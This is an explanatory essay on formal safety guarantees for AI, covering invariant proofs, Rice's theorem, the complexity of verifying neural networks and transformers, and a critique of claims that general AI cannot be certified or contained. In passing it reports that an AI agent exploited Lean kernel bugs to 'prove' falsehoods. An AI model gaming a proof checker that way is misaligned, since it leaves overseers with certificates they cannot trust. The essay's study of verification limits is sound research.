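# Narrow and General AI: Which Systems Can Carry Lasting Formal Safety Guarantees

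## What a formal safety guarantee is

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, and not only trial runs, to establish that a program behaves as it should. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that such proofs can give lasting safety only to narrow AI, by which he means here a system whose input-output behaviour has stopped changing. A general system, which he defines as one that can carry out any computation and keeps rewriting itself, can at best pass a safety check at a single moment. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, had already contrasted a fixed tic-tac-toe program, which people can verify from its source code, with a self-improving superintelligence.

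Judging the claim takes some vocabulary and two classical theorems. A traffic light will do for most of it.

### A proof about a traffic light

A main road crosses a side road, and each has one light, red or green. The program below controls both. One pass through the loop is one step.

```
start:  main = red, side = red, turn = main road, n = 0
repeat forever:
    if either light is green:
        set both lights red; give the turn to the other road
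    otherwise:
        set the light of the road whose turn it is to green; n = n + 1
```

The *specification* is a precise statement of what must or must not happen, in this case that the two lights never show green at the same time. The *model* is the mathematical object that the proof is about. Here it consists of four variables and the rules for changing them, and leaves out the bulbs, wires and drivers. The *proof* shows that the model meets the specification, in steps that a machine can check. The *assumptions* are whatever the proof doesn't establish but must be true for its conclusion to apply to the actual crossing, for instance that a lamp turns red when the program sets it to red. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar set of parts for AI systems: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that connects the two.

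The variable n counts how often a light has turned green. It has no upper limit, so the program never returns to an earlier state, and nobody can check all its states one by one. A finite proof can still cover them all using an *invariant*, a property that holds in every initial state and that every step preserves. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, require a safety proof of this kind to establish both of these conditions and a third, that the property excludes a violation.

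The property "at most one light is green" holds at the start, when both lights are red. A step that begins with a green light ends with both red, and a step that begins with both red turns exactly one green, so every step preserves the property. By induction, the property holds after any number of steps, and because it rules out two green lights, the specification holds too. The proof doesn't require running the program and doesn't depend on n, so it applies however long the system operates.

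However, the guarantee holds only for these rules. If the program could rewrite its own loop, someone would have to show that the new rules preserve the property too. A *persistent guarantee* covers such changes along with the rest of the system's future. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem on self-modification concerns this stronger kind of guarantee.

The proof does not remove all risk either. Kang and Kim identify four remaining sources: the program that checks the proof may contain an error, the mathematical theory behind it may be inconsistent, the specification may fail to capture what people meant by safety, and the model may not match the deployed system. Proof checkers have had such errors. Lean, a proof assistant, checks mathematical proofs through a small core called the kernel. Kang and Kim report that its developers fixed one soundness bug in the kernel in version 4.32.1 and three further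 soundness issues in version 4.34.0, both in 2026. An OpenAI agent had turned one of those into two ways of "proving" a falsehood. An inconsistency in the underlying theory is less likely, since every proof in the theory relies on it and logicians have studied it for a century.

### Tests, probabilities and official certificates

People also use the word "guarantee" for weaker evidence, such as passing tests. A test covers only a finite part of one run. If somebody adds a line to the controller that sets both lights green when n reaches a million, every test that stops earlier will pass. More generally, Gumbau Mezquita notes that for any finite range of cases the testers cover, there is a program that passes all of them and fails on the next.

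Kang and Kim express the point in logic. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, run on input x for s steps, has broken the specification. A machine can check any single case of this by running P for s steps. The safety of P is then the statement

$$\forall x\,\forall s\;\neg \mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s),$$

that is, for every input and every number of steps there is no violation. Logicians label statements of this "for all" form $\Pi_1$, and statements of the form "there is a case that passes the check" $\Sigma_1$. One bad run refutes the safety statement. A list of good runs establishes it only if somebody knows that the list is complete.

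A statistical bound extends beyond the cases tested, but it weakens over time. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a system that works in units, each correct with probability at least p if the earlier ones were correct. The probability that n units in a row are all correct is then at least p to the power n. With p = 0.95, that is about 51% for 13 units and 0.6% for 100. For any fixed p below 1, the bound approaches zero as n grows, whereas the invariant's guarantee does not weaken. A bound near zero guarantees almost nothing, but it does not mean that the system will fail.

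A regulator's certificate is an institution's decision that the evidence before it, which may include tests, audits and occasionally proofs, meets its rules.

### Sound, complete, decidable, tractable

A *verifier* is a program that takes other programs as input and certifies some of them. It is *sound* if it never certifies a program that violates the specification, and *complete* if it certifies every program that meets it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects every traffic controller is sound and one that certifies every controller is complete. Neither verifier is useful, because its result doesn't depend on whether the controller meets the specification.

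A class of yes-or-no questions is *decidable* if one algorithm answers every question in it correctly and in finite time. For example, a controller with two lights and a turn but no counter has eight possible states. The controller above, with its counter n removed, visits four of them, and listing those four determines whether the controller is safe. The same method works for any program with a fixed amount of memory, because m bits can take at most 2^m configurations.

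*Tractable* is stricter and requires that the time needed grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Listing every configuration is not tractable, since the number of configurations for just 300 bits has 91 digits. Limiting the running time does not make the problem tractable either. We can decide whether any program breaks its specification within T steps by running it for T steps, but *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) adapts a classical argument to show that no checker can be both always right and much faster than that. One can write a program that defeats any faster checker by running the checker on the program itself and then doing the opposite of what the checker predicts. A limit of 10^15 steps takes only sixteen digits to write down, but answering the question for the worst program takes on the order of 10^15 steps.

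These are worst cases over a class. Give the turn-taking controller a 300-bit counter, and the short invariant proof works exactly as before.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program ever stops when run on a given input. If programs have unlimited memory, no algorithm can answer this correctly in every case, however long it runs. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual argument. Suppose an algorithm H always answered correctly. We could then write a program q that takes a program p as input and uses H to determine whether p stops when given its own text. If H returns "yes", q enters an endless loop. If H returns "no", q stops at once. When q is given its own text, it therefore loops forever if H returns "yes" about this run and stops if H returns "no". H is wrong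 about q in both cases, so no such algorithm exists.

Hamkins and Nenu find that Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which most textbooks credit with proving the halting problem undecidable, instead proved related problems undecidable, including whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument for the halting problem in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

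*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) extended the result from whether programs stop to almost everything else about what they compute. A *semantic property* is a property of the function a program computes from inputs to outputs, regardless of its code. It is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. In modern terms, Rice's theorem is that no non-trivial semantic property is decidable over the class of all programs. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which can be settled by counting them.

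The proof turns a supposed algorithm for the property into an algorithm for the halting problem, a manoeuvre that computer scientists call a reduction.

1. Suppose that an algorithm D decides, for every program, whether it has the property. Suppose also that a program which never stops on any input lacks the property.
2. Since the property is non-trivial, some program has it. Choose one and call it g.
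3. Take any program M and any input w for which somebody wants to know whether M stops. Write a new program B. On an input y, B first runs M on w and throws away the result, and then runs g on y and returns what g returns. Writing B is a matter of pasting code together, and it requires no knowledge of whether M stops.
4. If M stops on w, B returns the same outputs as g on every input, so B has the property. If M does not stop, B never gets past its first task on any input. It computes the same function as the program that never stops, so it lacks the property.
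5. Run D on B. A "yes" means that M stops on w, and a "no" means that it does not. D would thus solve the halting problem, so D cannot exist.

If the program that never stops has the property, choose a g that lacks it and read D's answers the other way round.

Taken literally, the theorem is about programs that return outputs, but a traffic controller runs forever without returning any. A safe controller and a lethal one are therefore identical as functions from inputs to outputs, so Kang and Kim redo the reduction for violations that occur during a run. At the crossing, the turn-taking controller can be made to simulate one more step of M on w after each of its own steps, and to set both lights green if M stops. This controller violates its specification exactly when M stops, so an algorithm that sorted all controllers into safe and unsafe would solve the halting problem. The argument requires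 little more than that the simulation itself does not disturb the lights and that a violation remains possible after it. Li and colleagues use the same construction for goals, with a system that simulates a program and switches to another goal if the program stops.

Running an unsafe controller on the right input for long enough will reveal the fault, but no amount of running can confirm that a controller is safe, because one that has yet to fail looks the same as a safe one.

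Kang and Kim prove that even a very capable AI model cannot get around this limit by making good guesses. Their result covers any system in which a computable method, however well trained, proposes inputs that might break a program, a checker tries each one, and a computable rule decides when to stop. Every such system will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. Better guesses are useful because they find more faults for a given amount of testing, but failing to find a violation still does not prove that a program is safe.

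### One program at a time

These theorems rule out a single algorithm that always stops, is never wrong and accepts every program as input. They do not show that a proof is impossible for any particular program. The turn-taking controller above has a proof, however powerful the programming language it is written in.

In the technical sense, the safety of one fixed program is always trivially decidable, because either an algorithm that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. People still need a reason to believe the right one, which a proof provides.

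The Busy Beaver problem shows how far case-by-case work can go. The problem is to find the longest run that a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) of a given size can make before it stops. No algorithm gives the answer for every size. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless proves that the answer for machines with five states and two symbols is 47,176,870 steps. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops, and the proof assistant Coq checked all of it.

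Other small programs are hard to certify. Pérez-Acle describes one whose safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In the traffic-light version, each time n increases, the program also tests whether 2n + 2 is such a sum, and it sets both lights green if it is not. This controller is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18. Certifying the controller would require proving the conjecture, even though the controller is not intelligent, has a narrow task and never modifies itself.

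In any consistent theory whose proofs a machine can check, some safe programs cannot be proved safe. If every safe program had a proof, a computer could decide safety for every program by searching for a proof of safety and for a violation at the same time, since one search would always succeed. The reduction showed that this is impossible. The lack of an algorithm that settles every case does not mean that nobody can prove a particular case, though it is easy to make this mistake when the case is a powerful AI system.

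### Verifiers that may answer "don't know"

An automatic verifier for arbitrary programs can be sound if it need not be complete. Such a verifier is *conservative*, meaning that it certifies what it can prove and otherwise returns "don't know". The Busy Beaver researchers wrote many tools of this type. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that return HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN, each specialised in one pattern of endless behaviour.

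A very simple conservative verifier for the crossing tries the specification itself as the invariant. It checks that the lights are not both green at the start, and that no step can lead from a state without two green lights to a state with two. If both checks succeed it certifies the controller. The turn-taking controller passes. Now consider another design, which runs from the counter alone:

```
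start:  main = red, side = red, n = 0
repeat forever:
    look at the remainder when n is divided by 4
        0: set main green        1: set main red
        2: set side green        3: set side red
    n = n + 1
```

This controller is also safe, but the verifier returns "don't know". In one state that satisfies the specification, n is 2, the main light is green and the side light is red. The next step from that state would turn the side light green too. The program never reaches that state because it always turns the main light red one step earlier, but the verifier cannot establish this from the specification alone.

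A person can help by supplying a stronger invariant: the main light is green only when the remainder is 1, and the side light only when it is 3. This holds at the start, and each of the four cases preserves it. Since no number leaves both remainders, the two lights can't both be green. A better verifier might find this invariant unaided, but nobody can build one that finds them all. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct, for any sound verifier, a safe program that the verifier will fail to certify. The program is a controller that keeps both lights red while it searches for the verifier's approval of its own text, and sets both green if it finds it. If the verifier ever approved this controller, both lights would turn green, and the verifier would have certified an unsafe program. A sound verifier therefore never approves it, so the lights stay red forever and the program is safe but uncertified.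 The program is longer than the verifier by only a roughly constant amount, between 938 and 949 characters in Pérez-Acle's four examples.

Such programs are contrived, and ordinary ones can be much easier to check. Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small test language, and his sound methods determined whether a program was safe for 98.2% of them, without an error. Programs this short are far simpler than working software, so the result shows only that the worst case need not be typical.

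Conservative verifiers are already in everyday use. Pérez-Acle cites the eBPF verifier, which protects the core of an operating system by admitting only extension programs that it can prove safe. In proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program must also supply the proof, so the receiver only has to check it. Kang and Kim say engineers should design systems that contain AI agents to be provably safe from the outset, instead of building them first and looking for a proof later. The two controllers show how design can affect whether a proof is found. Both put the lights through the same sequence (main green, both red, side green, both red), but the simple verifier certifies only one of them. When a verifier returns "don't know", an engineer can often make the program certifiable by rewriting it without changing its behaviour.

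## Narrow and general as a difference in what a system can compute

Gumbau Mezquita distinguishes narrow from general AI by the kind of mathematics in which a system works. Rewriting a controller can make it certifiable, but doesn't change the kind of mathematics it works in. A narrow system works within a structure where an algorithm can tell true statements from false ones. His example is the real numbers with addition and multiplication, which logicians study as *real closed fields*. A general system has to be able to compute every computable function, and Gumbau Mezquita argues that it must therefore contain the arithmetic of the whole numbers. The definition depends on *expressivity*, the range of functions that a system can compute or of statements that a logic can express, and not on the number of tasks a system performs.

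### Real closed fields

Take the statements that one can build from variables for real numbers, addition, multiplication, 0, 1, "less than", the logical words "and", "or" and "not", and the phrases "for every real number" and "there is a real number". One of them is

$$\forall b\,\forall c\;\big[(\exists x\; x^2+bx+c=0)\;\leftrightarrow\; b^2\ge 4c\big].$$

This is the school rule for when a quadratic equation has a solution. The right-hand side means the same as the left but no longer contains "there is". Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can translate every statement of this kind in this way, removing each "for every" and "there is" in turn. This leaves only comparisons of particular numbers, such as 0 < 3, which a computer can check, so the theory is decidable. A real closed field is any number system in which exactly the same statements are true as in the real numbers.

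Tarski's translation also explains why no formula in the language picks out exactly the whole numbers, even though each of them is a real number. Such a formula would be true of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and false of every number in between. The translation would turn it into a combination of polynomial equations and inequalities in one variable. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere changes sign only finitely many times, so the combination could switch between true and false only finitely often, but a formula for the whole numbers would have to switch infinitely often.

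### Whole numbers and self-reference

*Peano arithmetic* is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. It includes the principle of induction, on which the traffic-light proof relied. (Gumbau Mezquita writes that first-order logic, in which the statements above are phrased, is too weak to contain Peano arithmetic. The usual axioms are first-order statements, so this is a slip.)

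Kurt Gödel found that whole numbers can stand for texts. He gave each symbol a number and used these numbers as the exponents of successive primes. A text whose symbols have the numbers 3, 1 and 4 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5⁴ = 15,000. Every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the text can be recovered from its code, and facts about the text become facts about divisibility. A program's run can also be written as a text that lists the contents of its memory at each step. "Program p stops on input w" then becomes "there is a whole number that encodes a run of p on w ending in a stop", which Gödel's methods express using only addition and multiplication. An algorithm that recognised every true statement of arithmetic would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

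Proofs are also texts, which makes self-reference possible. Let F be a consistent system of axioms that includes Peano arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check.

1. Write a formula A(x) with the meaning "F has no proof of the statement that results from putting the number x into the formula with code x".
2. A(x) is itself a formula, so it has a code. Call it a.
3. Put a into A(x). The statement that results from putting a into the formula with code a is A(a) itself, so A(a) is true exactly when F has no proof of it.
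4. If F did prove A(a), that proof would have a code, F could check it, and F would then prove the opposite of A(a) too. F is consistent, so it has no proof of A(a), and A(a) is true.

This is the core of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. If we assume slightly more than consistency, F cannot disprove A(a) either. The construction fails at the outset in the language of real closed fields, because no formula in that language means "x is a whole number".

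Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that an algorithm can decide every statement about the whole numbers with addition alone. These numbers are just as discrete, so Gumbau Mezquita is not quite right to attribute the difference to discreteness. Theories of the real numbers, which are continuous, can also be undecidable. Adding the sine function and π to the real numbers makes it possible to define the integers as the solutions of sin(πx) = 0. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, cite a proof that the theory of the real numbers with sine, the exponential function and the constants π and log 2 is undecidable.

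He also writes that a system becomes Turing-complete as soon as it accepts repeated multiplication of whole numbers. But a language in which every loop has a fixed number of repetitions can multiply whole numbers too, and it is not Turing-complete, because all its programs stop and a Turing-complete language must include some that run forever.

### The cost of a decision

Gumbau Mezquita writes that for narrow systems, "tractable universal certification is possible". Tarski's theorem supports only part of this claim, because it establishes decidability but not how long a decision can take. In 1974, Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved, without relying on any unproved assumption, that any algorithm for deciding statements about the real numbers takes exponential time in the worst case, even if the statements contain no multiplication. The best-known general method, which George Collins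 published in 1975, can take time that is doubly exponential in the number of variables.

The worst cases alternate many times between "for every" and "there is". Questions about a network are usually simpler. For example, "Is there an input in this range for which the output exceeds the limit?" uses only "there is". But even this simpler kind of question is hard to answer about ordinary neural networks.

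A *ReLU network* passes its input through layers of units. Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The language of real closed fields can express this rule, so a ReLU network is narrow by the expressivity definition. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that verifying such networks is *NP-complete*. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a correct "yes" answer in polynomial time, given suitable evidence. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

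Guy Katz and colleagues had made the same claim earlier, but their proof had gaps. They proposed to guess a bad input and run the network on it, but gave no limit on how many digits the guess might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess, for each unit, whether its sum is positive. Once these guesses are fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find a bad input that fits them, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. A network with k units has up to 2^k such patterns, and no known method avoids checking very many of them in the worst case.

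The proof of hardness turns logic puzzles into networks. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when none is. A network can test many such conditions at once and add up the results, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when the sum can reach the number of conditions. The problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. It becomes tractable if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed bound, but this helps little with networks of useful size.

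Efficiently certifying every narrow system would therefore require P = NP even for the simplest kind of network, and is impossible for the full theory of the reals.

### Networks with smooth units

Many networks use smooth functions instead of ReLU, such as the sigmoid, σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), or the closely related tanh. Exact questions about these networks involve the real exponential function. Tarski asked whether the theory of the real numbers remains decidable when this function is added. The problem dates from the 1950s and was still unsolved when Isac and colleagues wrote their paper.

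They prove that verification is decidable for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a fourth function, τ(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1), if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. One direction is simple. Wherever y = σ(x) occurs in a question about a network, replace it by the equation (eˣ + 1) · y = eˣ, and do likewise for the other functions. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would then answer the question. For the other direction, Isac and colleagues have to recover the exponential function and multiplication from the network's units. They obtain the logarithm from the identity

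$$\sigma^{-1}(x)-2\tanh^{-1}(x)+\tau(x)=\ln x \qquad (0<x<1),$$

and with logarithms they can turn multiplication into addition. This step needs τ, which few real networks use. With sigmoid and tanh alone, a positive answer to Tarski's question would make verification decidable, but verification might turn out to be decidable without it.

A network with three layers of tanh units that controls a heating valve is narrow AI by any everyday standard, yet nobody knows whether verifying such networks is decidable. Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm guaranteed to finish with a correct answer for smooth networks in general, although the problem is known to be decidable for networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoid units. If an error of up to ε in the output is acceptable, the problem is NP-complete, and therefore decidable, as it is for ReLU networks.

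### Networks that run in a loop

A *recurrent network* updates its internal values each time it reads a new piece of input. A single update may be easy to describe in the language of the reals. The statement "the output exceeds the limit after some number of updates" is harder to express, because the number of updates is a whole number with no maximum.

How precisely a recurrent network stores its values determines which side of Gumbau Mezquita's line it falls on, so its wiring diagram alone is not enough to classify it. If the network has D values of k bits each, it can be in at most 2^(kD) states. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) note in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that it is then a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. If the values can have unlimited precision, a single one can hold an endless string of digits and serve as unlimited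 memory. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that recurrent sigmoid networks are Turing-complete in this case.

### One pass of a transformer

Today's language models are *transformers*, which read text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words). In each layer, every position gathers information from other positions by *attention*, which scores each of them and takes a weighted average based on those scores. Practical models use *softmax* attention, which gives every position some weight. Theorists often simplify this to *average hard attention*, which weights the top-scoring positions equally and ignores the rest, or to *unique hard attention*, which uses only one of the top-scoring positions.

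The simplest verification question is whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. Many safety questions take this form, such as whether a network accepts any message in which a key lacks its value.

A transformer that makes only one pass is not Turing-complete, because the pass always ends after a fixed number of layers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) nevertheless proves the question undecidable for a class of one-pass transformers with average hard attention, by encoding an undecidable tiling puzzle in the texts. The question remains undecidable even if numerical precision can grow only logarithmically with the text's length.

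Verifying a system that always halts can still be undecidable if its inputs can be any length. For example, suppose a program reads a number n, runs some machine M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then. The program halts on every input, but deciding whether it outputs 1 for some n is the halting problem. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends AI systems that are guaranteed to halt, on the ground that their alignment then becomes decidable. This holds for its worked example, a network whose input has exactly L bits, because one could in principle test all 2^L inputs, but a guarantee of halting is not enough when the input length is unlimited.

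Another undecidability proof, in *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025), shows the contrast between real and whole numbers inside a single network. It concerns transformers that check polynomial conditions on how many times each token occurs. For example, a network might accept a text with x copies of one token and y of another only if x² − 2y² = 1. Tarski's method can decide whether the equation has a solution in real numbers, but token counts are whole numbers, so the network accepts some text only if the equation has a whole-number solution. Deciding this for all polynomial equations is Hilbert's tenth problem, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do it. The result holds even for a very simple transformer that has no information about the order of the tokens.

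Verification is decidable for transformers with unique hard attention, but it can take a very large amount of computation. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that a transformer of modest size can check whether a text lists all the binary numbers of a given length in order, such as 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111. They refine this idea to build transformers of size polynomial in N that can count up to 2^(2^N), which is already more than four billion for N = 5. The shortest text that such a network accepts can therefore be enormous, and a verifier has to be able to determine whether any accepted text exists. This problem is *EXPSPACE-complete*, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

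### The same transformer in a loop

A language model usually makes many passes. In each pass, it produces a token and appends it to the text that the next pass reads. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) treats the number of these intermediate tokens as a resource, like memory or time. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) concludes from the literature that intermediate steps vastly increase what a transformer can do.

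*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) shows that, in a single pass, one type of hard-attention transformer can recognise only a restricted class of patterns. This class excludes "an even number of a's", which a two-state automaton can recognise. If the number of intermediate steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input, average-hard-attention transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time. With unlimited steps they are Turing-complete, because each pass can work out the next step of a Turing machine and the growing text serves as the machine's memory. A model with suitable weights could therefore be Turing-complete or not depending on the maximum output length its operator sets.

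The table summarizes the results. Besides NP and EXPSPACE, it includes PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, and NEXPTIME, the counterpart of NP that allows exponential instead of polynomial time. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in that class. The verification entries all describe the worst case over a whole class of networks, so an individual network may be much easier to verify.

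| System | Assumptions | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Exact arithmetic, rational weights, linear conditions on input and output | NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange |
| ReLU network with low-precision numbers | Fixed number of bits, conditions on individual bits | PSPACE-hard | Isac and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| Network with sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and τ | Exact real arithmetic | Decidable only if Tarski's exponential problem is; open | Isac and colleagues |
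| ReLU or sigmoid network | Tolerance of ε on the output | NP-complete | Isac and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| Recurrent network | Fixed precision | Finite automaton, so decidable | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Recurrent sigmoid network | Unlimited precision | Turing-complete | Isac and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| Transformer, one pass, unique hard attention | Texts of any length, rational weights | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
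| Transformer, one pass, average hard attention | Texts of any length, precision unlimited or growing with the logarithm of length | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Transformer, one pass, a simple softmax type | Texts of any length, unlimited precision | Undecidable | *The Counting Power of Transformers* |
| Transformer, one pass, softmax or average hard attention | Texts of any length, fixed number of bits | Decidable; NEXPTIME-hard if position information is unrestricted | Sälzer and colleagues |
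| Transformer, one pass, average hard attention | Texts of at most n tokens | NP-complete in n; NEXPTIME-complete in the number of digits of n | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Transformer with intermediate steps | Polynomially many steps | Solves exactly the problems in P | *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, citing earlier work |
| Transformer with intermediate steps | Unlimited steps and precision | Turing-complete | Sälzer and colleagues, citing earlier work |

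More realistic assumptions do not always make verification easier. Fixed precision makes verification decidable for transformers, but it raises the complexity for ReLU networks from NP-complete to PSPACE-hard, because rounding destroys the linear pieces that the NP algorithm depends on. The rows for transformers are also not directly comparable. For instance, the unique-hard-attention model can restrict attention to earlier or later positions and break ties by position, but the fixed-precision model of Sälzer and colleagues has neither feature.

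### Chess engines, C programs and real computers

Chess is discrete, unlike a real closed field, but it is finite and therefore decidable. Gumbau Mezquita uses it to show that a finite problem can be too large to solve in practice, because no computer could work backwards through all of the roughly 10^44 positions. He adds that chess on an N × N board is PSPACE-complete, which is true if the rules limit games to polynomially many moves. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play takes exponential time without such a limit.

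Solving chess is also a different problem from verifying a chess engine. One would have to know which positions are won to certify that an engine never loses from a won position. But one can certify that it makes only legal moves by adding a routine that checks each move against the rules before the engine plays it, and proving that routine correct. The engine and the game are the same in both cases, so the difference in difficulty comes from the specification, which the expressivity definition leaves out.

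Another problem is that a single-purpose program in C can meet neither half of Gumbau Mezquita's definition. C is Turing-complete if memory is unlimited, meaning that for every computable function, some C program computes it. The traffic controller from the previous section would still only switch two lights if it were written in C. Its variant that tests Goldbach's conjecture works with sums of primes without any upper limit, so it belongs to arithmetic and not to the theory of the reals. But it cannot run other programs, so it is not Turing-complete either.

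Finally, every real computer has finite memory, so strictly by the definition, no physical computer is Turing-complete, and all AI systems, including any future superintelligence, are narrow. Strobl and colleagues give two reasons for still studying inputs of unlimited length. First, with a fixed maximum length, every set of texts is finite and the differences between types of machine vanish. Second, the maximum keeps rising in practice, and some of the theoretical limits already matter for short texts. For example, transformers fail to learn to tell odd from even counts in strings of 2 to 50 symbols.

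These are good reasons for using the idealisation to compare designs, but they do not make undecidability a property of real computers. Melo and colleagues accept that a real computer is decidable in principle. They suggest a practical limit of around 2^80 states, whereas a machine with one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000. For actual systems, the relevant barrier is the amount of computation that verification requires, and a short proof can sometimes avoid it, as with the 300-bit traffic controller.

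### Generality as breadth of tasks

Most people use "general AI" in a different sense, to mean a system that can do a very wide range of tasks, such as drafting contracts, debugging software and planning experiments, including tasks nobody specifically prepared it for. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave a well-known version of this idea in 2007, when they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On this view, generality is a matter of degree, measured by what the system accomplishes.

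Breadth and expressivity are separate properties. Many office printers accept documents in PostScript, a Turing-complete language for describing pages. Given the right file, such a printer can carry out any computation that fits in its memory, so it isn't narrow in the expressivity sense, although its only task is printing. Its software may never change, which would make it narrow in Gumbau Mezquita's other sense.

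A language model can be the reverse case. Suppose its weights are fixed, it reads at most 256,000 tokens, and it stops after writing 10,000. It may be able to answer questions in law, medicine and programming, but each answer takes a bounded number of steps, and the model computes a finite function. In principle, one could verify it by trying every input. This is infeasible in practice because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1,280,000 texts of the full length, not because of the halting problem.

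Applying Rice's theorem to general AI in the everyday sense therefore requires a further premise, that broad competence requires unlimited computation. People are evidence against this premise, because they have general intelligence in the everyday sense but only limited time, paper and patience for following instructions. The argument for it is that a system able to do any intellectual work should be able to follow any set of instructions, including those of an arbitrary computer program, for as long as necessary. Even if the premise were true, it would not separate general systems from narrow ones, because some printers can also run arbitrary programs.

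## The case that a fixed general system cannot be certified

Suppose that general AI does require unlimited computation. Gumbau Mezquita argues that nobody could then certify a general system, even one that never changed. His argument has five premises:

1. A general system is Turing-complete.
2. Safety is a semantic property, meaning that it depends on what a system does and not on how its code is written.
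3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property for all programs if inputs, memory and running time have no limit.
4. Assuming finite hardware does not help. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can determine, for every specification, whether it holds in all finite configurations.
5. Checking a single finite configuration is possible but PSPACE-hard in the worst case.

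He concludes that no verifier for general systems can be sound, complete and tractable. This is correct for a verifier that must handle every system, but it does not rule out proving a particular general system safe.

The previous section gave reasons to doubt that general ability requires Turing-completeness. The claim that safety is semantic is more plausible, but a verifier can still establish safety without analysing behaviour if a feature of the code guarantees it. Suppose a verifier accepts a traffic controller only if it turns lights green solely by calling one short routine, which always turns the other light red first. A text search can check this, and every program that passes is safe, whatever else it computes. The verifier rejects many safe programs, but it is sound and fast, and Rice's theorem does not rule it out.

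### Rice's theorem and a single system

Gumbau Mezquita infers from Rice's theorem that "any non-trivial alignment property of a Turing-complete AGI is undecidable". But such an AGI is a single program, and the theorem does not rule out a short safety proof for a single program, even a Turing-complete one.

For example, the turn-taking traffic controller could also accept any program as input, simulate one step of it after each of its own steps, and save the results in a file. With unlimited memory, this controller could carry out any computation, and no algorithm could predict for every input whether the simulation would stop. But the simulated program can't affect the lights, so the same invariant still proves that at most one is green. The controller in the earlier reduction was hard to certify only because it turned both lights green when the simulation stopped.

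Arguably, a general AI is useful only if it acts on what it computes. But if nothing restricts how it acts, verification is easy again, and the result is that the system is unsafe. A controller that obeys every program it receives will turn both lights green if given a program that does so, and that single input proves it unsafe. Verification is difficult when a system acts on its computations within some restrictions, and whether a proof exists then depends on the restrictions.

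*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, applies the halting problem to AI. As Melo and colleagues summarize it, the paper shows that two questions are undecidable: whether an AI system would harm humans, and whether people could contain it. The reduction is the same as for the traffic controllers, with harm to humans in place of two green lights. This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The operators of a particular system need evidence about that system in its container, not an algorithm that sorts all programs into harmful and harmless. They can also stop the system after a fixed time, whether or not it would ever have stopped by itself.

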